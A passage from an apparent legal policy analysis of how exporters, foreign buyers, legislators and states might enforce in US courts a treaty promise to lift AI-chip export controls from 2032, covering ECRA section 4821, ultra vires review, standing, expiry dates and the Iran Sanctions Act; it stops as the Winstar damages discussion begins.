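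### The limits of court-made remedies

The chip maker might argue that it can sue without authorization in the treaty, because the Supremacy Clause makes treaties law and courts exist to enforce the law. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center, Inc.* (2015). Companies that cared for disabled people at home had sued Idaho officials for paying them less than the federal Medicaid statute required. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Supremacy Clause governs which law judges apply when state and federal law conflict, but is "silent regarding who may enforce federal laws in court".

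Scalia accepted that courts have long ordered officials, including federal ones, to stop breaking the law. In 1902, for example, the Supreme Court allowed a business selling mental healing to sue a postmaster who was withholding its mail. But Scalia called this a judge-made remedy, which Congress can limit expressly or by implication. He found an implied limit in the Medicaid statute because Congress had provided a different remedy, withholding federal money from the state, and because the statute's standard for setting payments was too vague for judges to apply.

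Both reasons could hurt the chip maker. If the AI treaty sends disputes to arbitration, the government would argue that the treaty's drafters chose that remedy instead of lawsuits. If the treaty never defines "compliant" and the government disputes a certificate, a judge might find the standard as hard to apply as the one for Idaho's payment rates. The fixed date is much easier to apply, so the company should build its case around it.

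*Armstrong* is more useful to a company that is already a defendant. Scalia noted that once a case is properly before a court, the judge must apply federal law, whoever brought it. A chip maker that shipped without a licence could therefore argue in its defence that the clause had ended the licensing requirement.

A company would be reckless to rely on this defence for a large order. ECRA allows prison sentences and civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction, and an honest mistake is no defence to many civil charges. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that BIS could penalise a courier for helping with an unlawful export without proving that the courier knew the export was unlawful. FedEx had already paid $370,000 and $500,000 to settle two sets of charges over packages it carried for customers, and had given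 up its right to challenge those settlements in court.

### What section 4821 takes away

Congress has excluded ECRA from most of the APA, the statute the chip maker would most obviously sue under. The APA lets a person injured by an agency ask a court to set aside action that is arbitrary or contrary to law, and a self-executing treaty is law. But section 4821(a), in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, provides that, with two exceptions concerning penalties, functions exercised under ECRA "shall not be subject to" the APA's sections on rule-making, formal hearings and judicial review.

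This exclusion is older than ECRA. The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export control statute that exempted the Commerce Department's actions from judicial review under the APA. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on how agencies should work, addressed the subject in 1991 in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings*. Congress kept the exclusion when it replaced the 1979 Act with ECRA in 2018, so a court is unlikely to treat it as an oversight.

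FedEx tried to get around this by arguing that BIS is no longer exercising a "function" under ECRA when it exceeds its powers. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument as a restatement of the company's main claim, and also held that FedEx had forfeited it by raising it only in one sentence of a footnote. A chip maker could argue more carefully that the treaty had ended BIS's function on 1 January 2032. But the judge would then have to decide the whole dispute to find out whether the court could hear it, which judges tend to resist.

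Section 4821 helps a treaty partner in one way, because it also obstructs Americans who want to stop the government from keeping its promise. Plaintiffs normally use the APA to bring challenges like the air pollution lawsuit that delayed the opening of the border to Mexican trucks. Without the APA, a company or campaign group that opposed chip sales to China would find it much harder to delay a BIS rule lifting the controls. The promise therefore depends heavily on who is President, and a willing President could carry it out quickly.

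### Claims that BIS acted wholly outside its powers

Without the APA, the chip maker has only the narrowest form of the old court-made remedy, which is to argue that BIS acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. The leading case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). A statute barred the national labour board from putting professional and other employees in one bargaining unit unless the professionals voted for it, but the board did so without a vote. No statute allowed immediate judicial review, but the Supreme Court let the professionals sue because the board had defied a specific prohibition.

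The D.C. Circuit applied this approach to BIS in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In 2020 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, one of BIS's lists of restricted foreign companies, because officials concluded that it used forced labour. Changji denied this and sued.

Changji had a respectable legal argument. The part of ECRA that creates the list refers to a set of policy goals covering weapons, terrorism, foreign military programmes and critical infrastructure. Congress mentioned human rights only in a separate set of goals. Changji therefore argued that BIS could not use the list to punish human rights abuses.

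Under the D.C. Circuit's test, a plaintiff must show that Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review, that the claim cannot be reviewed any other way, and that the agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Changji failed on the last requirement because Congress had not forbidden the Secretary of Commerce to list human rights abusers, and the judges would not infer a prohibition from silence. ECRA also lets the Secretary take any other action needed to carry out the Act that is "not otherwise prohibited by law".

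FedEx and Changji both asked for an easier test, pointing out that section 4821 removes review under the APA but does not mention other kinds of lawsuit. The court refused in both cases, reasoning that an easier test would give plaintiffs nearly the same lawsuit that Congress had taken away.

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed how narrow the remedy is. The Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. The state of Texas and Fasken, a local landowner, objected, but neither had become a party to the licensing proceedings, as the statute required before they could go to court. The Fifth Circuit let them sue anyway under its own precedents on *ultra vires* action. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that plaintiffs often "dress up" an ordinary argument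 about an agency's authority as an *ultra vires* claim. The remedy is available only when an agency has acted entirely outside its powers and "contrary to a specific prohibition" in a statute. A chip maker would therefore not get an easier test by suing in Texas instead of Washington.

Unlike Changji, the chip maker could argue that a self-executing treaty ranks equally with a statute, and that from 2032 the model clause specifically forbids BIS to restrict exports to certified parties. It could also quote ECRA, since a restriction that violates such a treaty is arguably "otherwise prohibited by law".

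The government could respond that the courts have described a prohibition in a *statute*, so the company would have to persuade a judge to include treaties. It could also point out that "not otherwise prohibited by law" appears only in ECRA's catch-all power, and that BIS has other, more specific powers to control exports. Finally, BIS might say that it had not broken the clause because the buyer's certificate was defective. That argument would probably end the case, since the D.C. Circuit held that *ultra vires* review does not cover factual mistakes.

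The company would have its best chance if BIS admitted the certificate was valid but kept the licence requirement. Even then, the judges would apply what the D.C. Circuit called "an additional layer of deference" in foreign policy and national security. Another statute lets courts order a federal official to perform a duty owed to the plaintiff, but judges also require that duty to be very clear.

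*Changji* also creates a problem for a promise that the President keeps by regulation alone. If BIS wrote the 2032 date into its rules in 2027 and then ignored it, exporters might be unable to challenge that as *ultra vires*, because the D.C. Circuit doubted that breaking an agency's own regulation could ever qualify. BIS could also delete the date without asking for public comments. For a foreign government, a regulation is therefore weak evidence that exporters could enforce the promise.

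### Why constitutional claims rarely fit

Judges have been more willing to hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or that the President personally exceeded his powers. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* explains that courts apply the narrow *Kyne* test mainly where Congress has restricted review of an agency's action. It also argues that sovereign immunity should not bar suits seeking orders against officials who have acted unlawfully. A chip maker would therefore want to present the broken promise as a constitutional violation and sue the officials responsible.

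A plaintiff would struggle to turn a broken treaty promise into a constitutional claim. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution. Otherwise, every dispute about whether a President had followed a statute would become a constitutional one. A court would probably apply the same reasoning to a treaty.

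For a due process claim, the company would have to show that the government had unfairly taken away its liberty or property. Courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, and a company that had never received a licence would struggle to show that the licence was its property. FedEx argued that penalising it without proof of knowledge violated due process. The trial judge rejected the claim because the policy was a rational way to protect national security, and FedEx did not appeal on that point.

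The Constitution would help a chip maker more if BIS replaced the licence requirement with a charge. It forbids taxes on exports, so the company could bring a serious claim if BIS allowed chip exports to certified parties only in return for a percentage of the price. ECRA also forbids fees for licence applications. But the company would be challenging the payment, and a complete ban on exports would not raise the same issue.

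### Foreign buyers and trade associations

A foreign buyer can sue in an American court, as Changji did. Its standing would be somewhat weaker than the chip maker's, because BIS would normally refuse the licence to the American seller. The buyer would have to show that the seller would otherwise have delivered the chips. If chips were scarce in 2032, the government could argue that the seller would have sold them to somebody else. A buyer with a signed contract and a delivery date could rebut much of that argument.

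The buyer's first serious obstacle is the same exclusion from the APA. A data centre company in Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur probably also could not bring even the limited constitutional claims open to Nvidia, because the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A buyer owned by a foreign government would also face the difficulties that defeated Paraguay and Germany.

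A trade association may sue for its members if at least one of them could sue alone, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members do not have to take part individually. An association of chip makers would easily meet the first two conditions, and should meet the third if it asked for an order ending the licence requirement for everyone. It would find it harder to sue for each member's lost profits.

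The industry has a practical reason to sue through an association. Nvidia needs BIS's approval for many other sales and might not want to lead a lawsuit against the agency. An association would let companies share the cost and the risk, although it would normally have to identify at least one injured member. It could not rely instead on money it had spent campaigning against the controls, because the Supreme Court rejected that basis for standing in 2024. Section 4821 would apply to the association just as it would to its members.

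### Members and houses of Congress

A senator who voted for the treaty might feel that BIS had made the vote worthless. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a complaint of this kind does not normally give a legislator standing. Six members of Congress had voted against the Line Item Veto Act, which let the President cancel individual items of spending after signing them into law. They sued, arguing that the Act reduced the value of their votes on future spending bills.

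The Court ruled against them seven to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the alleged loss of power affected all members equally and was too abstract. Nobody had prevented them from voting or miscounted their votes, and Congress could still repeal the Act. The Act allowed any member of Congress to sue, but Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement of an injury.

A year later, New York City and a group of Idaho potato growers, among others, challenged the same Act after the President cancelled provisions that were worth money to them, and they won. The contrast suggests that a legislator who wants the AI promise enforced would do better to find a plaintiff with a financial loss, such as a chip maker that has lost a sale.

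*Raines* left in place an exception from a 1939 case. The Kansas Senate had split 20–20 on a proposed constitutional amendment, and the lieutenant governor had cast the deciding vote in favour. The 20 opponents could sue because, if that vote was unlawful, their own votes had been enough to defeat the amendment. The courts have kept this exception narrow. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by 31 members of the House over President Clinton's air war in Yugoslavia, reasoning that Congress had other ways to stop it. The members who sued in 2002 over the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also lost, partly because they lacked standing.

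A senator suing over the model clause would have an even weaker claim than the Kansas legislators. The Senate's vote would have taken effect, because the treaty would be in force. The senator would be suing because BIS was disobeying the treaty, and members of Congress have no greater right than other citizens to have officials obey the law.

Courts are sometimes more willing to let a whole chamber or legislature sue. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed Arizona's legislature to sue after voters gave its power to draw electoral districts to a commission. But in 2019 the Court held that one chamber of Virginia's legislature could not defend a districting plan, because the power belonged to the legislature as a whole. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let the US House sue over the Trump administration's spending on a border wall, because the House argued that it had refused to approve that spending. The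 Supreme Court set that judgment aside after the Biden administration stopped building the wall.

If the promise were an Article II treaty, the House would not have voted on it, so BIS could not nullify a House vote. The Senate could argue that the executive was ignoring terms the Senate had consented to, but it would keep all its power over future treaties. Either chamber would have a clearer injury if the executive spent money that Congress had forbidden it to spend, but continuing to require licences does not fit that theory well.

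A statute limiting withdrawal may also be hard to enforce in court. Congress has forbidden the President to leave NATO unless Congress or the Senate approves, but Executive Functions' *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs* calls it "far from clear" that anyone could sue to enforce the limit. If Congress wants a role in an AI agreement, it should ask for information. In 2020 the full D.C. Circuit held that a House committee had standing to enforce a subpoena. A committee could probably use the same theory to obtain records of licence refusals to certified parties, but it could not get the refusals reversed that way.

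### US states

A state would first have to show how the chip controls harmed it. In Arizona, for example, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips for Nvidia. Fewer exports might mean fewer jobs and lower tax revenue there, but federal policies often affect state economies. In 2023 the Supreme Court warned that relying on such indirect effects weakens a state's standing. Arizona would need to identify a specific tax and show how much of its revenue depended on sales to certified parties.

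Arizona could not sue on behalf of its chip workers either. States can sometimes sue private companies on behalf of their citizens, but the Supreme Court has held since 1923 that they generally cannot sue the federal government this way, because it represents the same citizens. Owning Nvidia shares through a pension fund would not normally let the state sue, because the injury belongs to the company.

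A more direct loss would give a state standing. Missouri had standing to challenge President Biden's student loan forgiveness in 2023 because a public corporation created by the state would have lost fees for servicing the loans. If a state university built an AI computer with a partner in a certified country, and BIS stopped it from sending its share of the chips, the state could point to a loss of its own. Section 4821 would then be an obstacle for the state, as it would be for Nvidia.

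### How much judges defer on foreign policy

*Japan Whaling Association*, which also involved an executive promise to another government, shows what a plaintiff can expect after getting past these barriers. In 1984 the Commerce Secretary told Japan that the United States would not certify it for undermining whaling limits if it gave up commercial whaling by 1988. Certification would have required the United States to cut the amount of fish Japan could catch in American waters by at least half. Conservation groups sued to force the Secretary to certify Japan anyway.

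The groups had standing because their members watched and studied whales, and the Supreme Court held that the APA gave them a cause of action, but they lost five to four. The statute did not say that every catch above the limit required certification, so the majority accepted the Secretary's reading as reasonable. The government was able to keep its promise because Congress had left it the discretion to do so. In 2032 the government could argue that Congress had left it the same kind of discretion to go on requiring licences.

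The Supreme Court has since withdrawn some of that deference. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, rather than accept an agency's interpretation just because it is reasonable. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, worries about the consequences for BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security" when it adds companies to the Entity List.

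This would help an exporter less than one might expect. Section 4821 still prevents most ordinary challenges, and *ultra vires* claims already faced a stricter test than the deference that *Loper Bright* ended. In the FedEx case, the D.C. Circuit also relied on a separate tradition of deference in foreign affairs, citing Supreme Court decisions on passports and travel to Cuba. *Loper Bright* did not clearly end that tradition.

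### How importers defeated the tariffs

Private companies can still win a major foreign trade case against a President. In 2025 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute for dealing with foreign threats, to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. For a time, the total tariff on most Chinese goods was 145 per cent. Five small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, and two other small businesses sued in a federal district court in Washington.

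In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The statute lets the President "regulate" imports during an emergency but does not mention duties, and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts also rejected the government's argument that it should receive more generous treatment because the tariffs concerned foreign affairs. The Constitution gives the power to impose peacetime tariffs to Congress alone.

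The tariffs had applied regardless of existing trade agreements. The plaintiffs might have argued that the President was breaking those agreements, but Congress has barred private suits under many of them, including the World Trade Organization agreements. The importers won instead by showing that Congress had never given the President the power he claimed.

They also had a much easier way into court, because paying a tariff is an obvious injury and Congress has given the Court of International Trade authority to hear tariff cases. According to Lawfare, the government had not questioned that court's power to review the President's actions, so the judges could interpret IEEPA in the ordinary way. An exporter suing under ECRA, by contrast, would have to show an extreme violation.

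The Supreme Court accepted the argument of the two businesses that sued in Washington, but ordered their suit dismissed because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. A statute that lets exporters sue should therefore name the court, or they could spend a year arguing about where to file.

Winning also took time. The lower courts suspended their own rulings (Congressional Research Service 2026), so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided the case in February 2026. Trump then kept many tariffs in place under other statutes, according to Executive Functions, which calls the case an exception to the general rule that Presidents win in foreign affairs. Even a ten-month delay could leave a chip buyer with a model that had already lost much of its value.

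### Turning the promise into a statutory limit

A treaty partner should therefore ask Congress to enact the promise as a limit on BIS's power. If the model clause exists only in a treaty, an exporter must show that the clause is self-executing, that a private company can invoke it, and that breaching it is *ultra vires*. A statute providing that BIS "shall not" require a licence after a certain date would settle the question of self-execution and supply the specific prohibition that Changji could not find. The exporter would then have a plausible claim even with section 4821 in place.

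It would be safer to provide a right to sue as well. Congress could add this invented text to ECRA:

> From 1 January 2032, no federal official may require a licence under this Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to export AI chips to a certified party. Any person who loses a sale or purchase because of a violation may sue in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, and section 4821(a) does not apply.

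The reference to IEEPA matters because that Act expressly lets the President prohibit exports in an emergency, and Presidents used it to keep the same regulations in force when earlier export control statutes lapsed. The words "any person" and "purchase" would let foreign buyers sue. The text should also say whether the court may review a finding that a certificate is defective. Otherwise, BIS could avoid the promise by disputing the facts.

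Repealing section 4821 alone would be less reliable. The government could still argue that Congress had left licensing decisions to BIS's discretion, which the APA does not let courts review. It could also invoke the APA's exception from rule-making procedures for the "foreign affairs functions" of the United States. The State Department interpreted that exception broadly in a March 2025 notice. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected courts to decide for themselves how far the exception reached, and thought the notice mattered most for laws that do not expressly allow judicial review. An express right to sue would avoid most of this argument.

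Congress can create a cause of action, but it cannot give standing to someone who has no real injury. Legislation would therefore help companies much more than it would help legislators or states. The table assumes that the clause is self-executing and that no later statute has overridden it.

| Plaintiff | Likely claim | First barrier | What Congress would have to enact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip maker | BIS blocked a sale that the clause allows | No cause of action, because section 4821 excludes review under the APA | A ban on the licence requirement and a right for exporters to sue |
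| Foreign buyer | BIS prevented delivery of chips it had ordered | Section 4821, if it can show that the seller would have delivered | The same ban, with a right to sue that covers foreign buyers |
| Trade association | Its members lost sales | Section 4821 | The same ban and a right to sue for its members |
| Member of Congress | BIS ignored a promise the member had voted for | Standing, under *Raines* | Probably nothing would work, because a statute cannot supply the missing injury |
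| House or Senate | The executive disregarded the chamber's decision | Standing | A duty to give the chamber licensing records, which it could sue to enforce; a right to sue over the controls themselves might fail |
| US state | The controls reduced its tax revenue or cost its residents jobs | Standing | A right to sue for states whose own agencies or universities lose sales; general economic losses would probably still not count |

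## Tying a later Congress: expiry dates, contracts and damages

If Congress in 2027 gave exporters a right to sue, a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote in 2031. Every statutory protection has this weakness, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from legislating. A treaty partner can still ask for arrangements that make the promise harder or more expensive to break. Congress could write an end date into the restriction, so that keeping it would require a new law. The United States could also sign contracts that oblige it to pay for every year of delay.

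### Why one Congress cannot bind the next

Suppose the statute implementing the model clause barred later Congresses from extending the chip controls without a two-thirds vote in both houses. Lawyers call this *legislative entrenchment*, an attempt by a legislature to stop its successors from changing a law by the same procedure used to pass it. If an ordinary majority extended the controls in 2031 and the President signed the bill, a court would almost certainly apply the extension and ignore the two-thirds rule.

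American lawyers took this principle from England, where William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that an act of Parliament cannot limit the power of later Parliaments. The Supreme Court accepted it in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). Georgia's legislators had sold a vast area of land in return for bribes, and the next legislature had cancelled the sale. Chief Justice Marshall agreed that a legislature can repeal whatever an earlier one enacted, but he held that Georgia could not take the land back from innocent people who had since bought it. A contract made under a statute can therefore give people rights that survive the statute's repeal.

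Defenders of the principle start from the Constitution, which gives every Congress the same legislative power. It provides amendments as a way to make rules that ordinary majorities cannot change, but an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. If Congress could entrench ordinary statutes, 51 senators could adopt a rule that took 67 votes to remove, and a party that expected to lose the next election would have an obvious reason to do so. Legislators also know less than their successors about the conditions in which a law will apply. That argument is unusually strong for AI, since nobody voting in 2027 could know what a chip on sale in 2032 would make possible.

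Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) that nothing in the Constitution forbids entrenchment, and that Blackstone's maxim depended on a theory of parliamentary supremacy that the United States never adopted. They add that legislatures already constrain their successors in ways that nobody considers unlawful, for example by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay. In their view, a legislature should be able to make a lasting commitment if it wants to.

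Erwin Chemerinsky and John C. Roberts (a law professor, not the Chief Justice) replied in 2003 that entrenchment would let a temporary majority take away powers that the Constitution gives to its successors. The comparison with debt also partly weakens Posner and Vermeule's argument, because a later Congress that dislikes a contract can still legislate and pay compensation, whereas an entrenched law would leave it no lawful choice. Courts have not adopted Posner and Vermeule's view, so a treaty partner could not rely on it.

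Congress can also use a weaker device, a rule that later statutes override an earlier one only if they say so. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, for example, applies to later federal statutes unless they explicitly exclude it. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a case about sentences for crack cocaine, the Supreme Court considered an 1871 statute with a similar requirement. It held that a later Congress remains free to depart from such a rule, even by implication, but that courts can use the rule as evidence of what Congress probably meant. An AI statute could provide that no later law restricts exports to certified parties unless that law mentions the promise. This would strengthen the manufacturer's case against a vague extension in 2031, but not against an explicit one.

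### What an end date changes

If a statutory restriction has no end date, lifting it takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the President's signature. If it has an end date, it lapses unless its supporters pass a law to extend it, and a President who wants to keep the promise can veto that law. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain the veto.

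Most chip controls are BIS regulations, so Congress would have to set an end date for BIS's power to restrict chip exports to certified parties. If Congress ended only a particular rule, BIS could write another. Drafters should also avoid a date like the one in the AI OVERWATCH Act, which may only mark when officials can start to relax the ban.

An end date works best when Congress is closely divided. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. President George W. Bush said he would sign a renewal, but Congress never sent him one, and the ban ended in September 2004. If the 1994 ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed a new law to end it, and they probably would not have got one. The date matters much less when a large majority wants to keep a restriction. Congress extended its ban on the immigration of Chinese labourers when it was due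 to expire in 1892, and did so again in 1902.

### The Iran Sanctions Act

In 1996 Congress told the President to impose sanctions on foreign companies that invested in Iran's oil and gas industry. The law, now called the Iran Sanctions Act, was set to expire after five years. Congress renewed it in 2001, 2006, 2010, 2016 and 2026.

The 2016 renewal of the Iran Sanctions Act is the best test of an expiry date as part of an international bargain. The year before, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Act was due to expire on 31 December 2016, so if Congress had done nothing, one of the main sanctions statutes would have lapsed less than a year after the relief began. Congress extended it to the end of 2026 by 419 votes to 1 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, according to Steptoe's *Iran Sanctions Extension Act Becomes Law Without President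 Obama's Signature*. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Obama thought the extension unnecessary and did not sign it, but under the Constitution a bill can become law without a signature if the President does not return it within ten days.

Iran complained, although the extension changed nothing at first. The administration kept waiving the sanctions, but the extension meant that a later President could use the Act again without Congress's help.

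The next expiry date fell at the end of 2026. In May 2025 Representative Brian Mast asked the House to pass a bill that would have abolished the date (Congressional Record, *Solidify Iran Sanctions Act of 2025*, 2025). Congress kept the date but moved it. In July 2026, at President Trump's urging, senators added a five-year extension to a bill on Russia sanctions (Jewish Insider, *Senate rolls Iran sanctions extension into Russia sanctions bill*, 2026). The bill's lead Democrat, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had first wanted to pass it without further changes, but later called restoring the Iran provision "a pretty simple yes".

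The bill cleared a procedural vote in the Senate by 86 to 12 (Jewish Insider). The Senate passed the bill, which extends the Act through 2031, on 7 August (Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2026). The House followed by 262 votes to 159 (ABC News' *House passes Russia and Iran sanctions bill championed by Sen. Lindsey Graham*, 2026), and Trump signed it on 18 September (Xinhua's *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law*, 2026). The dispute in the House was over new presidential powers to impose tariffs on buyers of Russian energy, so the closer vote there is little evidence of members' views on Iran.

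How Congress passed the extension should worry a treaty partner more than the margin. *Senate adding Iran sanctions to Russia bill* (Carney, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters the extension was "a late add" and that "we would do it anyway". An end date is meant to make Congress reconsider whether a restriction is still needed, but members can renew it with a few lines in a large bill that they want to pass for other reasons. Congress attaches chip controls to the annual defence bill in the same way, and a President who had promised to lift them might have to veto the whole defence budget.

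Each house could adopt a rule against extending the controls as part of another bill, but it controls its own rules and can usually waive them. By coincidence, the Iran Sanctions Act now expires on 31 December 2031, the day before the model clause falls due.

### A promise to ask Congress

The negotiators of the 2015 deal knew that the President could waive most of the sanctions but could not repeal the statutes behind them. The United States therefore promised to stop applying the listed sanctions once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed nuclear steps. It would later "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate" to end them permanently, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026). This second promise fell due eight years after the deal's adoption in October 2015, or sooner if the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material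 in Iran was in peaceful use.

A promise to "seek" legislation requires very little. A President could have kept it by sending Congress a draft bill, even if a committee then ignored it. It was also probably as much as President Obama could honestly offer, since majorities in both houses opposed the deal. A President in the same position who writes "the United States shall repeal" is promising something that only Congress can deliver.

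The promise never fell due, because President Trump ended US participation in the deal in May 2018, more than five years before the date. By November the government had restored the sanctions it had lifted. Trump's order of August 2018 relied on a national emergency over Iran that President Clinton had declared in 1995 and that Presidents had renewed every year since. Because the executive had given the relief by suspending restrictions, it could withdraw that relief without a new law.

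The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 requires the President to send Congress any agreement about Iran's nuclear programme within five days. The President cannot lift statutory sanctions during the congressional review, which normally takes 30 days. The Act covers political commitments as well as binding agreements. To stop sanctions relief, however, Congress must pass a resolution that can survive a veto. In 2015 Senate Democrats blocked a final vote on a resolution against the Iran deal.

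A similar review act for AI agreements might suit a treaty partner well. It would give opponents a fixed period to object, and a President with the support of 34 senators could still go ahead. But it would protect only waivers. The restrictions would remain law, and the next President could apply them again.

### The memorandum of June 2026

After a war that began in February 2026, Trump, Iran's President Masoud Pezeshkian and the prime minister of Pakistan signed a short memorandum on 17 June (NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement*, 2026). In the text published by Iran Watch, *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the United States "undertakes to terminate all types of sanctions" on a schedule to be set in a final deal. Until that deal, it would impose no new sanctions and would issue waivers for Iranian oil.

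The memorandum's drafting has several weaknesses that a chip agreement should avoid. It uses "undertakes", the verb that Chief Justice Roberts read in *Medellín* as a promise of later political action. It set no end date and only committed the two sides to agree on a schedule. It also promised in the name of the United States to end *all* sanctions, although The Business Times' *‘Tangled nest’* (2026) pointed out that some are mandated by law and only Congress can remove or amend them. The two sides planned to have the Security Council endorse the final deal in a binding resolution. That could have strengthened Iran's claim under international law, but the people who sued over Rhodesian chromite also had a binding resolution and still lost.

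Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) reported that senators of both parties insisted Congress had to review the agreement. Vice President JD Vance replied that the Justice Department had advised otherwise and that the administration could temporarily lift sanctions without going to Congress. On 22 June the Treasury licensed sales of Iranian oil until 21 August. By early July Iran was again firing on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, amid disputes over frozen Iranian money and other terms. The Treasury revoked the licence on 7 July, and the next day Trump said of the memorandum that "it's over". The Congressional Research Service's account leaves little doubt that fighting ended the memorandum, not Congress or a court.

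Three weeks later, the White House formally supported the bill extending the Iran Sanctions Act, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026). By then, no promise was still in effect for the extension to break. But if diplomacy had continued, the Act would have been due to expire on the same date, and the same large Senate majority would have supported renewing it. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that the two countries were negotiating again by 9 November. If they reach a deal, Trump can waive sanctions under the Act, but the Act now runs until the end of 2031.

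Executive Functions describes American policy on Iran as seesawing between Presidents because each acted largely alone. That is a fair reading of 2015 to 2026, though the sanctions statutes hardly changed.

### When the statute ends and the controls continue

Global Sanctions' *US Congress research service updates Iran sanctions report* (2026) noted that even if the Iran Sanctions Act had lapsed, the government could have punished the same conduct under other powers. The government has already used other powers to keep export controls in force after their statute lapsed. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the predecessor of ECRA, had expiry dates, and Congress repeatedly failed to agree on a replacement. The Act was out of force from August 1994 until Congress replaced it in August 2018, except for about nine months beginning in November 2000, when it was revived.

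The controls continued almost unchanged. Each time the Act lapsed, the President declared a national emergency under IEEPA and ordered the Commerce Department to keep applying the same regulations. In his August 2001 order, President George W. Bush based the emergency partly on the Act's expiry, citing the danger of unrestricted foreign access to American goods and technology. He and his successors renewed the declaration every year for 17 years.

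Courts accepted the practice. In 1976, during an earlier lapse, a California couple exported laser mirrors to the Soviet Union without a licence. The government had kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War statute that Presidents then used for emergencies. In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions. It refused to decide whether there had been a genuine emergency, and it found that Congress had known about this use of the power and not objected.

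An exporter in 2032 could try to distinguish these cases. Congress let the 1979 Act lapse because it could not agree on a new one, and few members wanted to abolish export controls. If Congress had deliberately ended the chip controls to carry out a treaty, a President who revived them would arguably be acting against its will. The government would reply that Congress had left IEEPA untouched. That statute expressly covers exports, so the importers' victory over Trump's tariffs would not help the exporter.

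The drafters should therefore close the emergency route in so many words. IEEPA already has exceptions, which courts enforce. It does not let the President block personal communications or the exchange of "informational materials", and in September 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied on those exceptions to stop the government from removing TikTok from American app stores. Congress could add an exception for chips. An invented provision might read:

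> The power to restrict exports of AI chips to certified parties ends on 31 December 2031. After that date no official may use this Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Arms Export Control Act or any other law to impose a similar restriction, unless a later statute refers to this section.

The Arms Export Control Act is listed because officials could otherwise reclassify advanced chips as military equipment and license them through the State Department. "Any other law" covers any powers the drafters overlooked. Under the last few words, judges should not infer an extension from vague language, although a later Congress could still ignore this rule.

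Congress would probably demand an exception for real emergencies. Cheating by a partner wouldn't require one, because the treaty can provide for withdrawing that partner's certificate. For war or something equally serious, the statute could allow new restrictions for 60 days and end them automatically unless Congress approved an extension. Under present law, Congress must pass a resolution to end an emergency, and the President can veto it. With an automatic limit, the people who want to restrict exports would instead have to get Congress to approve an extension.

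Even the best-drafted clause depends on somebody recognising that the condition for ending the restriction has been met. Congress attached such a condition to most of a 2010 statute that tightened the Iran sanctions. Those provisions end 30 days after the President certifies that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has verifiably dismantled its weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles, so they can last for as long as the President declines to certify. The model clause has a fixed date and needs only a certificate for the buyer's country, which is much better for the partner as long as BIS does not issue the certificate.

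### Paying for a change in the law

Even if a later Congress can extend the controls, a partner can try to make the United States pay damages for the extension. The main precedent, *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), arose from a banking crisis.

In the early 1980s hundreds of American savings institutions were failing, and the government's insurance fund did not have enough money to close them. Regulators persuaded healthier firms to take them over. In return, they let buyers count as an asset the amount by which a failing institution's debts exceeded what it owned. This asset, called supervisory goodwill, helped buyers meet capital requirements, and some could write it off over as long as 40 years. In 1989 Congress passed a law that stopped nearly all institutions from counting it. Three institutions sued. Regulators had seized two of them, and the third, Glendale Federal, had survived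 by raising private capital.

The government did not deny that Congress had changed the terms. It relied on two defences that would also appear in any suit over chip contracts:

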